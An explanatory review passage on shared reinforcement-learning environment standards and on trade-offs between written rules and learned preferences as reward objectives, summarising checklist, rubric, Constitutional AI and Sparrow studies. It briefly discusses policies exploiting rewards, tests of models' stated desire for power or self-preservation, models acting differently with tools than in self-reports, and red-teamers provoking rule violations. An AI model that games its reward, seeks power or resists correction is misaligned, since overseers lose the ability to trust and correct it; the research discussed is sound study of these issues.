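Hugging Face and Meta started OpenEnv together in October 2025. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) calls it "a protocol layer, not a reward framework". An OpenEnv environment has the same few calls to start a task, take a step and read the current state, whichever training program uses it. Developers package the environment with Docker, which bundles software with the system files it needs, and give its version in a manifest file.

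OpenEnv also has optional building blocks for rewards. Hugging Face's *Rubrics* explains that before these existed, every author invented a different form of reward function, and reusing one meant copying code. Hugging Face's *Concepts* lists blocks for weighted sums, gates and sequences. Two projects that use the gate block would combine their signals in the same way, but one might gate on a format check and the other on a unit test. The same documentation says that rewards are calculated inside the environment, while the June 2026 announcement describes plans to let other libraries define them. A record should therefore name both the environment and the library that calculated the reward.

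Hugging Face's *OpenReward Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes the Open Reward Standard as a protocol through which an environment exposes its tasks, tools, sessions and rewards. OpenReward's software requires the tasks in each part of a dataset to have a fixed order, which makes it easier for two projects to test on the same tasks. Each tool can return a number as a reward, but the standard leaves the environment's author to decide what earns a reward and how to calculate it.

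NVIDIA's NeMo Gym separates models, agents and resources. The resources part contains the tools and any reward logic, so a developer can switch models without rewriting the verifier. NVIDIA's *NeMo Gym is a library for building reinforcement learning environments* describes the software as in early development, with changing interfaces and incomplete documentation.

The protocols can also deliver rewards at different times. According to *generate-ors-env*, a third-party guide from skills.sh, the Open Reward Standard returns a reward with each tool's output, while NeMo Gym verifies the result after the whole task. Moving an environment from one to the other may therefore change which actions get credit, even if the total reward stays the same.

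| Project | Interface | Packaging and versions | Content of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| verifiers and Environments Hub | Python classes for tasks, harnesses and traces | Python packages; old versions remain available | Author's functions |
| OpenEnv | Common calls to start, step and read the state | Docker; version in a manifest | Author's choice, with optional building blocks |
| Open Reward Standard | Web protocol for tasks, tools, sessions and rewards | Same environment can run on different hosts | Author's choice |
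| NeMo Gym | Separate servers for models, resources and agents | Python library in early development | Author's code in the resources server |

It is unclear whether any of these projects has made results more comparable. The documentation explains how to build and share environments, which isn't evidence that published scores are now more consistent. One could test this directly by collecting papers that used the same environment, checking how many reported its version and settings, and regrading their models under one configuration. If the published scores were more consistent among papers that shared a library than among papers that didn't, the library probably helped.

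Sharing environments may even increase the number of reward definitions in use. According to *RFC008 Environment auto validation*, a proposal by OpenEnv contributors zkwentz, jspisak and Darktex, the hub has more than 4,000 environments, and it is increasingly hard to tell which are good. They propose automatic validation, and Hugging Face plans to measure each environment's quality and how much it contributes to a model's learning. Two environments could do well on both measures even if one accepts 12,501 when the reference answer is 12,500 and the other rejects it.

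For now, a project that uses a shared environment can publish its settings, the version of any judge model, and a lock file, which lists the exact version of every installed package. It should also store the responses and verdicts. If a company later withdraws the judge, other researchers can regrade the responses with a new one and compare its verdicts with the old ones.

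## Explicit rules and learned preferences as objectives: the evidence on trade-offs

A model trained to follow written rules can behave very differently from one trained to match people's choices. The earlier sections mostly compared these objectives by how easy they are to compute and how easily a policy can exploit them. A developer also has to ask which one leads to better behavior, including on requests nobody anticipated.

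Few experiments compare purely explicit rules with purely learned preferences. For Sparrow, DeepMind's 2022 dialogue agent, researchers wrote the rules, but a model trained on human labels predicted whether the agent had broken them. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model compares responses under a written principle, and a reward model is then trained on those comparisons. Most of the evidence is therefore about how much of the objective to write down, and how specifically.

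### Checklists against learned reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct comparison. The researchers had a 72-billion-parameter language model write a checklist of weighted yes-or-no questions for each of 130,000 user requests from WildChat. To find useful questions, the model listed the ways that answers of varying quality could fail. It then graded each response on each question 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the grades. If a program could check a question exactly, they averaged the program's result with the model's grade.

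The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generated two responses to each request. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question and trained the policy with DPO to prefer the response with the higher score. For comparison, they also chose the better response using two learned reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and using the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

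| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge, no checklist | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict, whole prompts | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench, requirements met | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

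On the difficult chat pairs in the original RewardBench, Skywork chose the preferred response 89.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the checklists. But training with Skywork lowered the policy's scores on IFEval and FollowBench, while training with checklists did not lower its score on any of the five benchmarks. The checklist seems to matter, because the same judge did worse on every benchmark without one.

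The paper's title overstates its results, though. The policy trained with Skywork scored 8.6 points higher than the checklist-trained policy on AlpacaEval and slightly higher on Arena-Hard. Correcting AlpacaEval for length reduces the lead to 4.4 points. Each objective did best on the tests that resemble it. FollowBench counts satisfied constraints, while AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a judge to pick the better answer overall. A developer who wants the model to do everything the user asked has a reason to choose checklists, but the results don't show that people would like the resulting answers more.

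The comparison also used fixed pairs of responses rather than training the policy for long against a live reward, so it provides little evidence about which objective is harder to exploit. When training started from a model without instruction tuning, checklists scored 51.7% on FollowBench, compared with 55.8% for simple imitation of WildChat conversations.

Checklists were weakest on safety, identifying the better response in 71.4% of RewardBench's safety pairs, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. One likely reason is that a checklist drawn from a harmful request mostly describes how to fulfil it. Viswanathan and colleagues don't offer checklists as a substitute for safety training.

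### Specific criteria, general principles and new situations

A checklist written for one prompt can be very specific, but a person or model has to write a new one for every prompt, while a general principle only has to be written once. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. In most runs, a language model wrote a separate rubric for each prompt, based on a reference answer. One run instead used a fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise and contains correct information. The generic list did worse because it missed each prompt's specific requirements and likely mistakes.

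In a smaller experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

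Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. Much of the gain therefore came from the expert knowledge in the reference answer, regardless of format. With that knowledge available, model-written rubrics worked about as well as human-written ones.

None of these baselines was a reward model trained on preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that rubrics work better than learned preferences. In the main runs, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the finished policies on HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues later found that its grading of medical rubrics became less reliable as training went on. GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions with known answers, provides firmer evidence. The policy trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher on it, in relative terms, than the one trained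 on plain ratings.

At the other extreme, Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested a single principle in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They asked a language model which of two responses was best for humanity, trained a reward model on its answers and then trained a policy against that reward model. A reward model based on four written principles for each of five traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation, detected those traits slightly better. But crowdworkers rated the single-principle policy almost as helpful and harmless as one trained on a longer constitution that targeted harmful behaviour, and the single-principle policy expressed less desire for power.

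The largest models in the study, with 175 billion parameters, could generalise from the short principle. The tests of problematic traits measured what a model said about itself, such as whether it would endorse a statement about shaping the world to serve its goals. A model that gives the harmless answer may still act differently when it has tools and a task.

A generic principle worked for Kundu and colleagues but generic criteria failed for Gunjal and colleagues, probably because the tasks require different amounts of information. A capable model can recognise a declared wish for power without further guidance. One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours, and its rubric requires about 150 milliequivalents, far less than the 780 that the standard formula gives. A grader told only to choose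 what is best for humanity would have to know the lower figure already.

Later work moved towards specific criteria. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* argues that a principle such as choosing the less harmful response leaves the grader too much discretion, and uses detailed propositions instead. Rubrics and checklists for individual prompts followed in 2025. In 2026, by contrast, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a judge that receives no written criteria. They regard rubrics as a special case of this approach, because a judge that reasons can come up with suitable criteria by itself. They also report that training the judge on the policy's own responses works better than prompting a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B.

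This judge is trained on tasks with verifiable answers, so its standards for open-ended requests must come largely from the model's earlier training, as in Anthropic's experiment. Nobody has written these standards down, and no annotator has chosen them for this purpose.

Using different objectives for different prompts can also help. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. That supports choosing the objective by prompt type, but the combination may also have done better because the policy practised on a wider range of tasks.

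### Reading and revising the objective

The clearest advantage of written rules is that people can read them. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), a legal analysis, contrasts explicit principles with human feedback, which leaves a model's values implicit in many choices.

A developer can't tell from reading a rule how a grader will apply it. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. The judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 55.7% to 84.8%, where guessing would score 50%. With the weaker judges, the rubric's text would have been a poor guide to the reward.

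Rules also become harder to inspect as their number grows. People can read and debate Sparrow's 23 rules in an afternoon. The medical dataset from Gunjal and colleagues contains nearly 155,000 criteria, and the checklist dataset has 130,000 lists. A developer can read the criteria for any one prompt, but in practice has to sample criteria across prompts to learn which responses the reward favours overall, much as one samples preference data.

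The strongest practical argument for rules is that they are easy to revise. OpenAI's rule-based reward needed only a few hundred labelled responses, whereas Sparrow's developers collected more than 14,000 annotated conversations. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, policies sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The researchers fixed this quickly by adding to every checklist a requirement, with the maximum weight, that the response address the request directly and suit its tone.

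Revising a reward, whether it uses rules or learned preferences, does not change a model that is already trained. The developer has to run the training again and check that the revision hasn't caused a new problem.

### Cases nobody foresaw

A cleaner who empties office bins knows not to throw away a laptop left on top of one, even though the contract doesn't forbid it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses the economics of such incomplete contracts to explain why rewards go wrong. People can't list every circumstance in advance, so they rely on shared norms and, if necessary, courts to fill the gaps. A policy trained on written rules has no such support unless the developer supplies it, so it can follow the rules but miss their purpose.

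To test how much Sparrow's rules left out, Glaese and colleagues asked some people to make the agent break one specific rule and others to make it say anything harmful. In at least 19 of 566 dialogues with the general instruction, people found harms that none of the specific rules covered, all involving dangerous information or misinformation. But people who aimed at a specific rule were better at getting the agent to break it. Few of those with the general instruction thought to ask for financial advice, for instance, even though their instructions listed it as an example. Testing a general rule can therefore reveal gaps in the specific rules, which remain useful for testing known risks thoroughly.

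Model-written rules can turn an unforeseen problem, such as an error in the prompt, into a requirement. One science prompt in the dataset from Gunjal and colleagues is about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The model that wrote the rubric copied the word and made explaining the effect of immulcifiers one of its seven criteria, with a weight of 4 out of a maximum of 5. A response that questioned the word instead of explaining the effect could lose that credit.

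Wrong rules can be more damaging than missing ones. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, negating the criteria in a rubric reduced the policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out lowered it gradually. If nobody knows what a good response looks like for a certain kind of case, it may be safer to write no rule for it. Omissions can still do harm when they all bias the reward in the same direction, as with the medical rubrics that rewarded extra content and barely penalised errors.

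Learned preferences have an advantage for responses that resemble those the annotators saw, because people can recognise a bad answer, including the laptop in the bin, without anyone having described it first. For other responses, the reward model still returns a score, but it is a guess. Like rules, preference data are an incomplete contract, because annotators compare only a tiny sample of possible responses, and the gaps are harder to find than in a list of rules.

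### Whose judgement the reward contains

Specific rules reduce the influence of individual labellers. Glaese and colleagues had two people rate each of 1,078 dialogues against every rule. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the raters' agreement was 0.53 on whether the agent had broken any specific harm rule, but only 0.37 on whether it had broken a general rule against harmful statements.

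Sparrow's reward model also benefited from explicit rules. A model given the text of each rule had a 0.85 probability of ranking a randomly chosen dialogue with a violation above one without, compared with 0.77 for a general safety classifier. With half the training data, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69. The rules may not explain the whole difference, because the rule model answered yes or no in words while the general classifier used an added output layer. The test set also had only about 160 dialogues.

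Writing specific rules shifts influence from the labellers to the people who write them. DeepMind decided that Sparrow shouldn't offer financial advice or claim to have opinions, and labellers who disagreed could only report whether it had broken these rules. But anyone who reads the rules can see what DeepMind decided.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a learned score hides such disagreements. Suppose annotators compare three replies to the bereaved user from the section on dividing the work. Reply A raises a difficult point, B is reassuring and C is bland. 60% of the annotators rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If they compare every pair equally often, the results are as follows.

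| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

With equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the replies by their average wins, a rule known as the Borda count. B therefore gets the highest score, about 0.31 above A. This gap predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, but 60% of annotators chose A. The order of A and B also depends on C, even though every annotator considers C worse than B. If the developer removes C, A scores higher than B.

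The developer can't tell from the final scores that there were two groups, or that one of them ranked A last. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response, so that the developer can use a wide spread as a sign of hidden disagreement. The developer still has to decide whose preference should count, a decision they would have had to make earlier if they were writing a rule.

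The choice between rules and learned preferences would matter less if people could translate preferences into rules without losing anything. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this is possible. A language model proposes principles that could explain a set of recorded choices, and the researchers reduce them to a short list. Another model then predicts the choices from the list alone. The more it predicts correctly, the more of the data the list has captured.

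*AutoRule*, which also derives rules from preferences, shows how much the result depends on the dataset. Rules from UltraFeedback, which a language model labelled, mostly concerned conversational quality, while those from MT-Bench, which human experts labelled, concerned following instructions and handling harder tasks. Individual rules also agreed better with the recorded choices on MT-Bench. The datasets differ in both prompts and labellers, so either could explain the contrast. The agreement measure ignored pairs that a rule did not distinguish, so a rule can score well and still explain few of the choices in the dataset.

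A list of rules can predict every choice annotators make without containing their reasons. If thorough answers usually won and were also usually longer, "be thorough" and "be long" would predict nearly the same choices, but using them as rewards would train very different policies.

### Who has the right to decide

OpenAI's rule-based reward starts from a safety policy, and the team assumed that the relevant stakeholders had already deliberated over it. Designing such a policy was outside the paper's scope. That is reasonable for an engineering paper, but it leaves open who the stakeholders are and what happens if they disagree.

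*Public Constitutional AI* describes Anthropic's approach as private constitutional AI and argues that the public should help write the principles. A written text makes this possible because citizens can propose and dispute amendments to it, which they could hardly do with a reward model's parameters.

Preference training can involve more people than a committee that drafts rules, but its annotators don't represent the public. A company chooses them, pays them and tells them what to look for. Adding more annotators doesn't remove the problem in the example above either, because the fitting procedure still resolves their disagreements without their knowledge.

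A public text could also give citizens a false sense of control. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out, following Kundu and colleagues, that a model uses its training data to interpret a phrase such as "good for humanity". This may favour perspectives that are common in those data, and developers might not be able to detect the bias before they release the model. Two communities that adopt the same sentence could get different behaviour, as could one community that adopts it for two different models. The paper also notes that more specific principles reduce these differences.

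The experiments in this section measure scores, win rates and rule violations. None tested whether the people affected by a model accept how its developer chose the objective, so the results don't measure legitimacy.

### The positions of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Model Spec, first released in 2024, describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. It ranks instructions by source, so that OpenAI's rules take priority over those of a company building a product, and the company's over the user's. Some rules are fixed, and others are defaults that companies or users can change.

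In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) describe how OpenAI trained reasoning models on the text of its safety specifications. The models learn to recall the relevant passages and reason about them before answering, and a grader with access to the specification supplies the reward. Guan and colleagues argue that a model can apply a policy more reliably if it has learned the text than if it must infer the policy from labelled examples. But a model can recall the right passage and still misapply it. And when the specification omits an unusual case or handles it wrongly, careful reasoning from the text won't necessarily produce a good answer.

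Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 relies more on judgement. Anthropic generally prefers explaining the reasons for good behaviour to imposing strict rules, and reserves absolute prohibitions for a few extreme cases, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. It accepts that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but its main objection is that training on them may generalise badly. A model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't serve the person, might come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping.

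That objection applies to the bereaved user. A rubric that always gives credit for recommending a therapist would reward the recommendation whether or not the user needs one. But a model trained to use judgement instead is hard to audit. If it gives this user bad advice, it may not have broken any rule, and reviewers may disagree about whether the advice was bad. Kundu and colleagues had described the same drawback in 2023, warning that a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model.

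The two companies' approaches are more alike than a contrast between rules and judgement suggests. Both publish a long text, set some fixed limits and leave much to the model's interpretation. They differ in what the model should rely on when the text doesn't settle a case. To find out which approach leads to better conduct, researchers would have to train the same starting model under each text and test both versions on cases written afterwards.

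### What a mixed reward inherits

Combining written rules with a preference score can correct some of the faults of each. For the agent Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues normalised the preference score and the average rule score separately, then added them. Training on the preference score alone made people like the responses much more often, but the agent also broke more rules when testers provoked it. Adding the rule score reduced the violations, and adding hostile conversations to the training prompts reduced them further. In the final system, testers got the agent to break the rule they were targeting in 8% of conversations.

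The training brought no improvement on several rules, however, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' wellbeing. They also suspect that many of the people who supplied preferences had never worked with the rules and sometimes chose responses that broke them. If so, the preference score rewarded some of the same responses that the rule score was meant to penalise.

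Both signals also failed to penalise bias that appears only across many responses. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, but reinforcement learning made its answers more stereotyped on average. On ambiguous questions about social groups, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 means no lean and 1 means always choosing the stereotype. An answer that names a male scientist breaks no rule, and an annotator has no reason to reject it, but hundreds of such answers are biased as a group if they hardly ever name a woman. Both signals score each response separately, so changing their weights can't solve this, and the developer has to test for the bias across many responses.

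Of the formulas described earlier, mistaken rules do the most harm in a gate, while annotators' prejudices do the most harm in a plain sum. Where no rule applies, the reward depends only on the learned score, and so on the annotators' preferences. For example, if the rules for the bereaved user cover only diagnoses and emergencies, the annotators' preferences will determine whether the reply raises the difficult point.

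Averaging the two scores can give credit to a bad response. In one example from Viswanathan and colleagues, the task was to translate a greeting into Spanish. The program that checked for Spanish gave a mostly gibberish response 100 and the judge gave it 0, so the response would earn half the credit for that question. Across FollowBench, using both still worked better for the instruction-tuned model, which met all constraints 75.3% of the time with both, 73.8% with the judge alone and 73.6% with programs alone. For the model without instruction tuning, adding the programs lowered the result from 55.3% to 51.7%.

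A developer who uses both rules and learned preferences can learn from the responses on which the two conflict. Each conflict is evidence that a rule is wrong or incomplete, that the annotators overlooked something, or that people want different things. Changing the weights would treat these cases alike, but the first calls for editing the rule, the second for collecting better comparisons, and the third for deciding openly whose preference the model should follow.
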